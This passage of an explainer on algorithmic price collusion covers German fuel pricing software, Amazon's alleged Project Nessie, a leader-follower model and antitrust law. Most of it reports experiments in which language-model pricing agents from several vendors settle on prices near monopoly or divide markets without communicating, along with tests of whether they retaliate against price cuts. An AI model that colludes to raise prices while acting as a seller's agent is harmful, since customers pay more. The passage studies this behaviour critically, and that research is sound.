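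Frick therefore tried a newer learning method, *soft actor-critic*, in the same kind of simulated market. One neural network, the critic, estimates how much each price will earn, and another, the actor, uses these estimates to choose prices. Unlike in Q-learning, each observation changes the estimates for nearby prices too, and the program can experiment more where its estimates are less certain. Some pairs of these programs reached collusive prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years at one price an hour. In 36% of the tests, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the other tests, a price cut typically raised profit by only hundredths of a percent.

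Six years is still longer than the German stations took. Training on past data could explain the difference, since the suppliers say their programs don't start from nothing. It is also possible that only the station managers learned. They may have needed a year or more to see that fast-reacting software had made price cuts pointless, and then changed its settings. Frick notes that the German timescale is similar to the one Byrne and de Roos (2019) found for human collusion in petrol retailing. The delay is therefore evidence of learning, but not necessarily by the programs.

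### A limit on price rises

Germany has since restricted when petrol prices can go up. After the Iran war pushed up oil prices in March 2026, the economics ministry proposed letting stations raise their prices only once a day. Siemroth (2026) predicted lower prices in the morning, higher prices in the evening and a gain for the firms. The rule took effect on 1 April and allows increases only at noon.

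Researchers at ZEW Mannheim and the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE) compared prices at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after that date. DICE reports that margins on petrol rose by about six cents a litre, with larger increases at small chains and independent stations than at large chains. The rule may have made undercutting less attractive, because a station that cuts its price can't raise it again until the next noon, while its rivals can match the cut within minutes.

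That explanation is tentative because the period was only four weeks, the war made oil prices volatile, and the comparison covers stations with and without pricing software. Many stations also ignored the rule. DPA's *Nearly one in five German petrol stations breached new pricing rule* (2026) reports 2,995 offenders among 15,240 stations.

### Project Nessie

In the German data, software followed price cuts. Project Nessie, an Amazon pricing algorithm, allegedly relied on other retailers to follow price rises. This allegation comes from a lawsuit that a group of states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, brought against Amazon in September 2023. The case has not yet gone to trial.

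According to the complaint, Amazon began testing in 2010 whether other online retailers tracked its prices. Many did, so Amazon could expect them to match some of its price increases. Nessie raised Amazon's price on specific products where it predicted that other stores would follow. It kept the new price if they did and went back to the old one if they did not.

Insurance Journal (2023), citing the complaint, reports that the algorithm set prices for more than 8 million items in April 2018 and that Amazon paused it in 2019. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC lawsuit makes new claims against Amazon* adds that Amazon allegedly turned it on at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and kept it off when the company expected scrutiny. The FTC says Amazon gained more than $1 billion from it.

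Amazon spokesman Tim Doyle told reporters that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie. He said the tool was meant to stop Amazon's price matching from producing unsustainably low prices, and that the company had stopped using it several years earlier.

The complaint also describes a separate anti-discounting algorithm. GeekWire quotes it as alleging that the Amazon executive Jeff Wilke believed this algorithm had worked as he envisioned, by "disciplining rival retailers who dare to discount". If both allegations are true, a retailer that tracked Amazon's prices had little to gain from cutting its own and could safely match an increase.

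### Why a leader and a follower sustain each other

The leader in such an arrangement wants the most profitable price, while the follower may only want to stay in line with the best-known shop without paying for its own research into demand. A small example shows how these aims fit together.

Take the market from the first section, where a seller's daily demand is

14 − 2 × (own price) + (rival's price)

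and each unit costs 2. Under competition, both sellers charge 6 and earn 32 a day. Now suppose that one of them installs a fixed rule: charge today whatever the other charged yesterday. Whatever price p the leader settles on, the follower will soon charge it too. The leader's demand is then 14 − 2p + p, or 14 − p, and its daily profit is

(p − 2) × (14 − p)

This is highest at p = 8, the monopoly price, where both sellers earn 36.

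The leader has no reason to undercut when both charge 8. If it drops to 6.5, it earns 40.5 on the first day, while the follower is still at 8. The next day the follower matches 6.5, and the leader's profit falls to 33.75. If the leader returns to 8 that day, it earns only 27, because the follower is copying the previous day's 6.5. The matching rule therefore punishes a price cut as reliably as a program that learned to retaliate would.

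Raising the price initially costs the leader money. On the day the leader goes from 6 to 8, its rival is still at 6, so the leader earns 24 instead of 32. If the rival follows, the leader gains 4 a day from then on and recovers the loss in two days. If the rival doesn't follow, the leader loses 8 every day until it restores the old price. Suppose the leader tries the higher price on 100 such products for a day, at a cost of 800. If rivals follow on 40 of them and the leader restores the old price on the other 60, it gains 160 a day and covers the cost in five days. If rivals follow on only five, covering the cost takes 40 days. An algorithm that predicts which price increases rivals will follow is therefore valuable to the leader.

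The follower gains as well, although it could do better in the short run. When the leader charges 8, the follower's most profitable price that day is 6.5, which would earn it 40.5 instead of 36. But if it stopped copying, the leader would soon return to 6 and both would earn 32 again. A simple matching rule keeps the arrangement going because it copies the leader's price without calculating whether another price would earn more that day.

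The follower doesn't have to match the leader's price exactly, either. The table shows the leader's best price in the same market against several fixed rules the follower might use, once the follower has adjusted its price.

| Follower's rule | Leader's price | Follower's price | Leader's daily profit | Follower's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition, no leader | 6.00 | 6.00 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
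| Most profitable answer to the leader's price | 6.29 | 6.07 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| 10% below the leader | 7.36 | 6.63 | 31.6 | 37.5 |
| 5% below the leader | 7.67 | 7.28 | 33.7 | 37.5 |
| Same price as the leader | 8.00 | 8.00 | 36.0 | 36.0 |

Customers pay much more when the follower always charges 5% less than the leader than when it calculates its best price each time, even though the 5% rule sounds fiercely competitive. The follower also earns more. The leader has much more to gain from raising its price when the follower's price is tied to it than when the follower only looks for its own best price. With the 10% rule, the leader earns slightly less than under ordinary competition, but it still can't earn more by cutting its price. At a price of 6, it would earn only 29.6, because the follower would drop to 5.4.

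Some experimental evidence supports the idea that simple rules can raise prices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) found higher market prices when sellers had preset pricing rules, and also when nudges steered them away from price wars.

The arrangement breaks down if the follower copies cuts but ignores rises. This rule protects an existing high price, because cutting is still unprofitable, but it can't create one, because the leader loses 8 a day while it charges more than the follower. Prices can then only fall. If a clearance sale or a typing error lowers the price at one shop, the others follow, and nothing brings prices back up.

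This is close to the problem that Amazon says Nessie solved. A program that raises a price and lowers it again if others don't follow is a sensible way to escape a downward price spiral, but also to raise prices that were already competitive. Amazon's and the FTC's accounts therefore agree on much of how Nessie worked, and the main question is where prices stood before it raised them. Amazon's explanation is plausible if it was selling the products below cost, while the FTC's is plausible if Amazon was already earning a normal profit on them.

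### Differences in speed

The follower in the example always reacts a day late, but real retailers differ in how fast they can change prices. Brown and MacKay (2020), in an earlier version of *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five large online retailers. Two could change their prices only once a week, one once a day, and two within the hour.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) presents a model in which simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even though no firm colludes. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains why. A firm that changes its prices slowly knows that a faster rival can undercut any price it sets, so it has little to gain from a low one. It charges more than the competitive price and accepts losing some customers. The faster firm charges a little less, still above the competitive price, and gets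 both more customers and a good margin.

The second row of the table, the first section's example of a committed seller, shows the same effect. The slow firm is committed because it can't change its price for a while. Equally fast software would remove that commitment but wouldn't necessarily lower prices. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* also shows that when every firm has a fast algorithm that responds to rivals' prices, the algorithms can support collusive prices without the usual collusive strategies.

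The German results fit the second of these predictions better than the first. Margins rose where all the stations had software. The model also implies some increase where only one of two stations had it, but Assad and colleagues found none there. The effect of a speed difference may have been too small to detect, since in the example it raises prices by less than 5%, compared with 33% for exact matching. Or the station without software may have been nearly as fast as its rival, since its staff could watch the same public price data.

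### The missing agreement

Under US law, price-fixing requires an agreement between firms. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A firm that watches its rival's price and responds has not agreed to anything, even if both firms know that prices will be high as a result. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm's own decision to adopt pricing software would not violate competition law in most jurisdictions, so the German stations' margins could rise by a third without anyone breaking the law.

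There are practical reasons for requiring an agreement. High prices can come from high costs or strong demand as well as from collusion, and when people coordinate tacitly, the rule they follow exists only in their heads. A judge would also struggle to order a firm to ignore its rival's prices. The second reason is weaker for software, because its pricing rule is in the code. Clark and Ershov describe proposals to prohibit particular rules, or to test an algorithm in simulated markets and flag it if it retaliates against price cuts. Such tests may miss the rules that raised prices most in the table above, since those rules only tell the seller to match a rival or stay slightly below it.

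An agreement is easier to allege when competitors use the same supplier. Plaintiffs brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They argue that RealPage was the hub of a coordinated scheme and the landlords were the spokes. The Nessie case had no such hub, and the retailers that followed Amazon's prices may not have known that the algorithm existed.

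The FTC's complaint (2023) therefore relies on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation and can apply to a single firm, on state laws, and on Section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Section 5(a) is the important one for Nessie because it doesn't mention agreements, and the FTC argues that it covers a firm that deliberately raises prices where it expects its rivals to follow.

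Judge John Chun accepted in 2024 that the FTC's Nessie claim could be valid. The law firm BCLP considers the ruling significant because he let the claim stand under Section 5 alone, even though it involved no communication or agreement between competitors, and he did not discuss Amazon's market power. The FTC had not succeeded with such a standalone claim since at least the 1980s. BCLP advises companies to check whether their own algorithms encourage competitors to raise prices in a similar way.

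The ruling is limited because a judge at that stage has to assume that everything in the complaint is true. ABC News' *Judge rules the FTC can proceed with antitrust lawsuit against Amazon* reports that Amazon pointed this out in its response to the decision. The theory also depends on a firm that sets out to make others follow, so it would be harder to apply to two petrol stations whose programs each learned separately that undercutting is unprofitable.

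On 16 October 2026, Amazon asked the court to drop the claims about Nessie and about its fulfilment business before trial (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The FTC asked at the same time to narrow one of Amazon's defences. Each side opposed the other's request in late November (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). The trial was originally due in October 2026 and is now planned to start in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Amazon had asked for a further delay because of a parallel case in California, but the judge refused on 9 October.

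## Four vendors' language models in one market: who raises the price and who profits

Q-learning programs need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach high prices, and a price-matching rule needs someone to write it. A large language model avoids both problems because it has already learned from a vast amount of text, and a seller only has to describe the task in ordinary words. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) was the first paper to show that such models also settle on high prices in a full pricing market.

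### Two sellers running on GPT-4

Fish and her co-authors replaced the Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market with two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each agent set one firm's price for 300 periods. In every period it received its unit cost, a price above which nobody would buy, and a record of both firms' prices and its own sales and profit over the last 100 periods. It also received the plans and insights it had written for itself in the previous period, because the model has no memory between calls. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit. They did not include the demand formula, any suggestion of collusion or the fact that the rival was a program.

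The researchers tried two versions of the instructions that differed only in a few lines. The "profit" version repeated that the agent should do nothing to undermine profitability, while the "volume" version included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. Under the profit version, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price of 1.92. Under the volume version, average profit corresponded to a collusion index of about 0.55. When the researchers asked agents with the profit version whether a lower price sells more, they answered yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder in the volume version did not give the agents new information.

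The agents' plans may help explain the difference. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mention a price war, but 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one, and about 60% of these come from the profit wording. A model's written plans need not be the reason for its actions, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the plans affect prices. They reset a run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and cleared its insights file. The next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers cleared the insights in both cases, so the opposite effects must come from the sentences.

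Actual retaliation was mild. Under the profit wording, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's next price was about one cent lower on average. Under the volume wording, the response was a fifth of that. Responses that small would hardly make undercutting unprofitable, so the expectation of a price war probably did more to keep prices high than retaliation did, although Fish and colleagues interpret the pattern as a scheme of rewards and punishments.

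In another test, one agent had the profit wording and the other the volume wording. Both charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the profit wording charged the higher price but earned less.

### Four vendors and one demand formula

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, studied the same split among models from different companies. The models were Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each market had four sellers, and Lee tested 11 combinations of models: four with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 periods per run. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were a shortened form of Fish and colleagues' profit wording.

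Each seller's share of the customers follows from the four prices:

share = A ÷ (1 + A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄), where A = e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25)

The variable A measures how attractive a seller's offer is, and the 1 stands for buying nothing. A price cut of 10 cents multiplies A by about 1.5. Each unit costs 1 to produce. At the competitive price of 1.33, each seller serves about 25% of customers and earns 0.081 per period. At the monopoly price of 2.05, each seller serves 19% and earns 0.201, and 24% of customers buy nothing.

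Undercutting is tempting in this market. If three sellers charge 2.05, the fourth earns most by charging about 1.60. It then serves 59% of customers and earns 0.355. The critical discount factor, if retaliation means a permanent return to competition, is therefore

(0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.081) ≈ 0.56

With two sellers, the same formula gives only 0.39.

The agents were told to maximise cumulative profit over the long run, so one that followed this literally would have a discount factor well above 0.56. But a language model has no discount factor that a researcher can look up, and a prompt is an unreliable way to set one. Fish and colleagues told some agents that profit now is better than profit later, and their average price stayed at about 1.69. A blunter instruction may be more effective. When Keppo and colleagues told one agent to maximise only its immediate profit, its patient rival's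 price settled at 1.65, well below the study's collusive benchmark of 1.80.

### Markets with a single model

The four models behaved very differently when each faced only copies of itself. The table covers the last 50 periods, except for the opening prices, which are averages over all the markets each model took part in.

| Model | Opening price | Final price | Collusion index | Runs that settled |
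|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

Claude's sellers usually converged on a single price within 15 periods and stayed there. Half of DeepSeek's runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, and the other half settled at prices between 1.6 and 2.2.

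GPT's index was negative because its sellers priced too high, not because they competed. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that most customers stopped buying. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last. This result comes from a very small model with almost no reasoning. When Fish and colleagues repeated their two-seller experiment in February 2026 with the much stronger GPT-5.2, its profits corresponded to an index of about 0.43.

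Gemini's average obscures a similar failure in four runs, where all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and each earned 0.034, less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 1.79 would have earned 0.54, about 16 times as much, but none did. The agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

Those four runs are hard to explain by retaliation, because no sensible threat could make such a cut unattractive. Ordinary undercutting also often went unpunished. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude lowered their price after about half of all new undercuts. After that, Gemini did so 22% of the time and Claude 18%. If an undercut started a permanent price war only 22% of the time, the critical discount factor would rise from 0.56 to 0.85, and the agents' actual responses were milder than a permanent price war. Prices seem to have stayed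 high mainly because the agents stopped changing them.

### What happens when the models mix

Overall, Lee found no clear evidence that different models coordinate less well than copies of the same model, even though each has to anticipate a rival that reasons differently. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The individual mixtures varied much more. Gemini and Claude together had an index of 0.92, the highest in the study. Gemini and DeepSeek had 0.73, compared with an average of 0.48 for their separate markets. Without Gemini, mixing seemed to lower profits. Claude and DeepSeek had an index of 0.33 together, compared with a separate average of 0.52. The market with all four models had an index of 0.02, and half its runs ended near the competitive price.

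Lee explains that the market freezes at whatever prices the agents have reached when they stop adjusting. Gemini opened at exactly 3.00 in every run and then lowered its price, but it stopped at a higher price than any other model. A partner that also stopped adjusting then stayed near Gemini's price. Gemini may also have benefited from being paired with Claude. Only one of their 20 joint runs ended far above the monopoly price, compared with four of Gemini's own runs, probably because Claude's lower opening price drew Gemini down from 3.00.

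These differences are suggestive at best. None of the seven mixtures differs significantly from its single-model average on Lee's main test after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Lee collected the runs on two successive days, and the index for Gemini and GPT rose from 0.05 on the first day to 0.65 on the second. The drop in the four-model market looks more reliable because it was almost the same on both days.

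The effect of GPT on stability is much clearer. Of the 120 runs without GPT, 102 settled. When two of the four sellers used GPT, only 6 of 60 did, even though Gemini on its own had settled in 19 of 20. GPT moved its price slightly towards its rivals' in each period. The other model responded to this movement as a signal, which gave GPT a new price to follow. A single GPT seller was often enough to prevent settling, as only 5 of the 20 runs with all four models settled.

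### The model that raises the price earns less

Gemini did most to raise prices, but its partners usually earned more from the higher prices than it did. The next table shows the average final prices and each model's collusion index in the two-model markets.

| Pair | Final prices | Collusion index of each |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini / Claude | 2.09 / 2.07 | 0.88 / 0.95 |
| Gemini / DeepSeek | 1.85 / 1.79 | 0.59 / 0.87 |
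| Claude / DeepSeek | 1.59 / 1.53 | 0.27 / 0.39 |
| Gemini / GPT | 2.05 / 2.07 | 0.52 / 0.17 |
| Claude / GPT | 1.50 / 1.60 | 0.25 / −0.32 |
| DeepSeek / GPT | 1.47 / 1.63 | 0.26 / −0.48 |

In every pair, the model with the lower average price earned more. DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. GPT did badly because it was late to follow price changes, so its price was often above its partner's just after a cut and below it just after a rise. The gap between Gemini and Claude was small, and they tied in 14 of 20 runs. Lee reports the same order in the market with all four models, except that Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, at 0.16 to 0.12, with Gemini at 0.09 and GPT at −0.29.

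If Gemini charges 1.85 and DeepSeek charges 1.79, the demand formula implies that a DeepSeek seller makes 7% less on each unit than a Gemini seller but serves 27% more customers. The DeepSeek seller therefore earns 0.197 per period and the Gemini seller earns 0.167. Both earn at least twice the competitive profit of 0.081, so both benefit, though unequally. DeepSeek gains far more from sharing a market with Gemini, since its index in its own markets was only 0.24.

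A Gemini seller could have closed the gap by matching the price of 1.79, which would have earned it 0.187 if no other seller had changed its price. But matching might have led to further undercutting, as in DeepSeek's own markets, half of which fell to the competitive price through one-cent undercuts. By not responding to small undercuts, Gemini gave up some profit to DeepSeek but probably prevented a similar fall. DeepSeek also held back from a larger cut. One of its sellers could have earned 0.257 for a period by dropping to 1.51, but Gemini might have responded to that.

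### What the theory of price leadership predicts

In price leadership, one firm sets a price and others follow it. *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, by d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, analyses a market in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the rest, the "fringe", accept it. The cartel can raise the price only by selling less. The fringe gets a disproportionate share of the benefit because it sells at the higher price without restricting its sales. Lee argues that Gemini acts as the cartel and its followers as the fringe.

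The comparison is good, but the theory doesn't always favour the follower. Lee also cites *Collusive Price Leadership* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1990), where the leader earns more. In that model, one firm announces a new price and its rivals match it. A rival still prefers to follow if the leader is sufficiently better informed. DeepSeek instead priced slightly below Gemini, which favours the follower.

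Followers also have to know whom to follow. Harrington's *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (2011) assumes that firms all expect price rises to be at least matched, but have no shared understanding of who should lead or what price to aim for. Prices then rise, but fall short of the best collusive outcome. Lee's agents had no such understanding either, and Gemini became the leader because it always opened at 3.00. Gemini and DeepSeek fell short of the monopoly price, as Harrington's model would suggest, but Gemini and Claude reached it.

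A follower's advantage may also shrink with time. *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors* (Liu, 2024) models a market in which less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to more patient ones. Lee's followers, however, kept their lead for the 150 periods after prices settled.

A competition-law case like the one over Project Nessie targets the firm that led prices up, but in Lee's markets that firm would often have gained less than the sellers pricing just below it.

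### Whether the roles belong to the models

Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The experiment can't fully support that because it used only one set of instructions, one kind of market and the cheapest model from each vendor, with reasoning at its lowest setting. The agents also had to work out demand from 20 periods of history. A seller with good sales data might notice much sooner that a price of 3.00 was costing it most of its profit. The finding also comes from a single preprint, and vendors change the models behind these names every few months.

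*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the roles are fixed. In its harsher market, where the cheapest seller serves every customer, two agents ran on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, but one saw the full price history and the other only a summary. When both could see each other's prices, the agent with the full history mostly stayed at the highest allowed price, and the other priced below it and took 86% of the profit. When the researchers hid rival prices from the agent with the summary, the roles reversed and the agent with the full history took 75%.

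The profit split also changed with reasoning. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra replaced Gemini and rival prices were visible, the two agents shared the profit equally with reasoning off, but the agent with the full history took 96% with medium reasoning. Each of these results comes from a single run, so they show only that the roles can change. Bichler and colleagues have firmer evidence, from five runs per setting, that the information an agent receives affects the price level. In a two-seller market like Fish and colleagues', agents that saw raw price histories charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history cut the price index roughly in half.

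## Two agents that divide two markets between them

In the simulated markets described so far, each seller had one product and could coordinate only on its price. Two firms that sell the same two products can also coordinate by each leaving one product to the other. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* that language-model agents divide a market this way almost immediately and without exchanging messages.

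### Two firms and two products

Both firms in the experiment can make products A and B. In every round, an agent running on a language model decides how many units of each product its firm will make, up to 100 in total. The two firms' versions are identical, and the price of each product depends on how much of it they make between them:

price = 100 − (total quantity ÷ 2)

Economists call this kind of competition over quantities *Cournot competition*. In the main test, the first firm makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, while the second firm makes A for 50 and B for 40.

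Each agent's task was to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. It received its quantities, market shares, profits and prices from the last 30 rounds, along with plans and insights it had written for itself. It received no information about its rival's profits, the number of rivals, or the game's 50-round limit.

Lin and colleagues measured specialisation with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one. Under ordinary competition in this market, the coefficient would be 0.27. It was significantly higher in all 10 runs, and in 8 of them each firm settled at roughly 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other.

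Those runs used OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one that Lin and colleagues show in detail, the coefficient reached 1, meaning each firm had completely given up its more expensive product.

### What division is worth

A firm's most profitable quantity of a product, given what its rival makes, is

100 − own cost − (rival's quantity ÷ 2)

For product A, the first firm's best quantity is then 60 minus half the rival's quantity, and the second firm's is 50 minus half the rival's quantity. Both conditions hold when the first firm makes 46.7 units and the second makes 26.7. The price is then 63.3, and the first firm earns 1,089 on A while the second earns 356. The firms' roles are reversed for product B, so each earns about 1,444 a round in total.

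If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, its most profitable quantity is 60 units. The price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Each firm loses 356 on the product it drops and gains 711 on the one it keeps. A firm that withdrew on its own would only lose the 356, so withdrawing pays only if the other firm does the same.

The first firm can gain for one round by re-entering market B. While its rival makes 60 units of B, the first firm's best quantity is 20. This lowers the price of B from 70 to 60, and at a cost of 50 per unit the firm earns an extra 200, which raises its profit for the round from 1,800 to 2,000. If the rival responds by competing in both markets from then on, the first firm earns 1,444 in every later round, 356 less than if it had stayed out of B. Whether this threat deters re-entry depends on the firm's discount factor, the weight it puts on next round's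 profit relative to this round's. The critical discount factor, the lowest at which the threat works, is 200 ÷ (2,000 − 1,444), or 0.36.

The same steps with all costs at 50 give a much higher threshold.

| Each firm, per round | Costs of 40 and 50, reversed | All costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit when competing in both markets | 1,444 | 1,111 |
| Profit when dividing the markets | 1,800 | 1,250 |
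| One-off gain from re-entry | 200 | 312.5 |
| Loss in each later round | 356 | 139 |
| Critical discount factor | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Market division is easier to sustain when each firm has lower costs in a different market. A firm that re-enters its rival's market earns less on each unit there because its costs are higher. It also has more to lose from a return to competition, since under division the lower-cost firm produces every unit in each market.

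The threshold depends on the gap between the costs, not their level. It is still 0.69 if all costs are 40, but drops to 0.15 if each firm makes one product for 40 and the other for 60. If the more expensive product costs 70, the threat becomes unnecessary. The monopoly price is also 70, so a firm that re-entered would have no profit margin, and division is the Nash equilibrium.

With equal costs, firms can also do better than dividing the markets if both stay in both markets and each makes 25 units of each product. This earns them the same 1,250, but the best deviation gains only 156, and the critical discount factor is 0.53 instead of 0.69. The firms also don't have to settle who gets which product, a choice for which equal costs offer no focal point.

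The results with equal costs fit this reasoning. Lin and colleagues found that the firms made roughly similar amounts of both products, and that total output was occasionally close to the monopoly level. But the agents may not have reasoned about patience or threats. An agent that simply makes more of whichever product is cheaper to make would also specialise when its costs differ and spread its production when they don't.

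Division was also uncommon in a second experiment, where the firms set prices, started with the same costs and could pay to lower the cost of either product. In seven of ten runs, one firm grew rich enough to dominate both products. The firms took one product each in only two runs, and in the remaining run both firms sold both products at the same high price. The instructions had even encouraged specialisation, by telling agents that they did not need to sell both products and that, if they couldn't match a competitor's price on one, they should consider the other.

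### Efficient specialisation or collusion

Some specialisation is good for everyone. Under ordinary competition, the high-cost firm for each product makes 26.7 units, each costing 10 more than it would at the other firm. Moving that production to the low-cost firm would save 533 a round across the two products, even if prices stayed the same. Customers lose only when the remaining firm uses its monopoly to cut output.

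The next table shows how each pattern affects customers, calculated from the paper's demand and cost figures. *Consumer surplus* is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay.

| | Total quantity of each product | Price | Profit of each firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition in both markets | 73.3 | 63.3 | 1,444 | 2,689 |
| Full division at the monopoly quantity | 60 | 70 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
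| 80 units of one product, 5 of the other | 85 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 3,613 |

Under full division, the two firms together gain 711 compared with competition. Of that, 533 comes from savings on production and only 178 from restricting output. But customers lose 889, more than the firms gain, so the overall effect is still harmful.

In the most common result of the main test, with output of 80 and 5 units, the price is lower than under competition. Customers are about a third better off, and the firms earn slightly less. The firms have specialised, but they have not colluded in any useful sense, because they do not benefit and no one else is harmed. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the agents often produced too much to maximise their profits, but still treat the pattern as market division.

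Their case is stronger where the firms also restricted output. In one run, a firm took over the whole market for its cheaper product and found the monopoly quantity, although its rival kept overproducing. At that quantity, customers pay 70 for the product instead of the competitive price of 63.3.

### Fear, inertia or nothing to gain

Lin and colleagues suggest that the agents "implicitly collude to discourage competition", which would mean that each firm stays out of the other's market to avoid retaliation. Research on pricing gives this idea some support. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises evidence that language-model agents avoid price cuts partly because they "fear" retaliation.

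In the typical run, though, a firm had little reason to expand in the other firm's market. When the rival makes 80 units, a firm's best quantity of that product is 10, and going from 5 units to 10 would add only 12.5 to its profit. The rival's overproduction was enough to keep the firm out, without any threat of future punishment.

The same runs contain good evidence of inertia. A firm making 80 units of its cheaper product could have earned about 253 more per round by making 57.5. This would have raised the price for its rival too, so the rival would have had no reason to retaliate. The firms still rarely tried anything else. The agents' instructions may have contributed, since they were to explore many allocations but lock in on one once confident that it was the most profitable.

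Fear of the incumbent's response is a more plausible explanation where the incumbent had cut its output to about 60 units, because re-entry was then worth 200. But Lin and colleagues did not test how the incumbent would have responded to re-entry, or what the other firm expected it to do, so their results can't show whether fear or habit kept the other firm out in such a case.

Division can also arise among programs that cannot retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) studied Q-learning programs that sell in several market segments and found that they raise profits mostly by allocating segments among themselves. The programs learn in a single state, so they can't respond to a rival's past actions. Collusion declined and became more uneven as the number of segments grew. The standard theory of *multimarket contact* predicts the opposite for rational firms. In that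 theory, firms can punish a deviation in every market where they meet, so additional markets should never make collusion harder.

### An experiment that could tell

Researchers can easily test in a simulation whether a firm would punish re-entry, because they can copy the market and force a deviation in the copy. Tran and Yu (2026) did this for prices in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They forced one agent to cut its price for a single period and compared its rival's next prices with those in the original. Both versions used the same random seeds, so apart from some technical noise, only the price cut could cause a difference.

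A seller that lowers its price after a rival does isn't necessarily retaliating. In the researchers' market, a seller that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price, by 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. Of the nine language-model setups they tested for pricing without further training, only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responded by more than that baseline in a way that counted as punishment, matching a 10% cut in full. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation, in up to 16% of their responses, but never retaliated when the researchers gave them a reason to.

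The same test would be easier to interpret in Lin and colleagues' market, where firms choose quantities, because ordinary profit-seeking and retaliation would move output in opposite directions. Suppose the firms have divided the products and each makes 60 units, and researchers force the first firm to make 20 units of B for one round, then watch how much B the second firm makes in the next. If the second firm expects the 20 units to continue and wants the highest profit on B, it should reduce its output to 50. If it is inert, it will stay at 60. If it retaliates, it will make more than 60 or enter the market for A. When firms set prices instead, ordinary profit-seeking and retaliation both call for a cut, so only the size of the cut can distinguish them.

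The researchers would also have to check that re-entry loses money over the following rounds, because a rival can respond to a deviation without making it unprofitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) repeated Calvano and colleagues' test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs. After a forced undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices nearly always recovered afterwards. But in 1,023 of the pairs, a much higher share than Calvano and colleagues had found, at least one program could have earned more by switching to its best response to the other.

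This test still can't show whether fear kept a firm out, because an agent may fear retaliation that would never have come. To find out, the researchers would need to change what the agent expects, for example by truthfully telling the first firm that its rival's quantities are fixed for the rest of the game. An agent that had stayed out for fear of retaliation should now enter the market for B, where it can earn up to 200 a round, while one that had stayed out from habit should remain out. The researchers would also need a comparison group that received an equally long but irrelevant message, since any new information might make an agent reconsider its plans.

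Retaliation may also depend on how developers train their agents. Tran and Yu trained small language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earns a reward. Models trained against copies of themselves learned fixed pricing rules that ignored the rival, while models trained against a rival that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. In four of nine training runs, when two copies of such a price-matching model then competed, they held a high price and punished a 10% cut, although the researchers had rewarded each model only for its own profit. The punishment was too weak to make small cuts unprofitable.

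### A written ban and external enforcement

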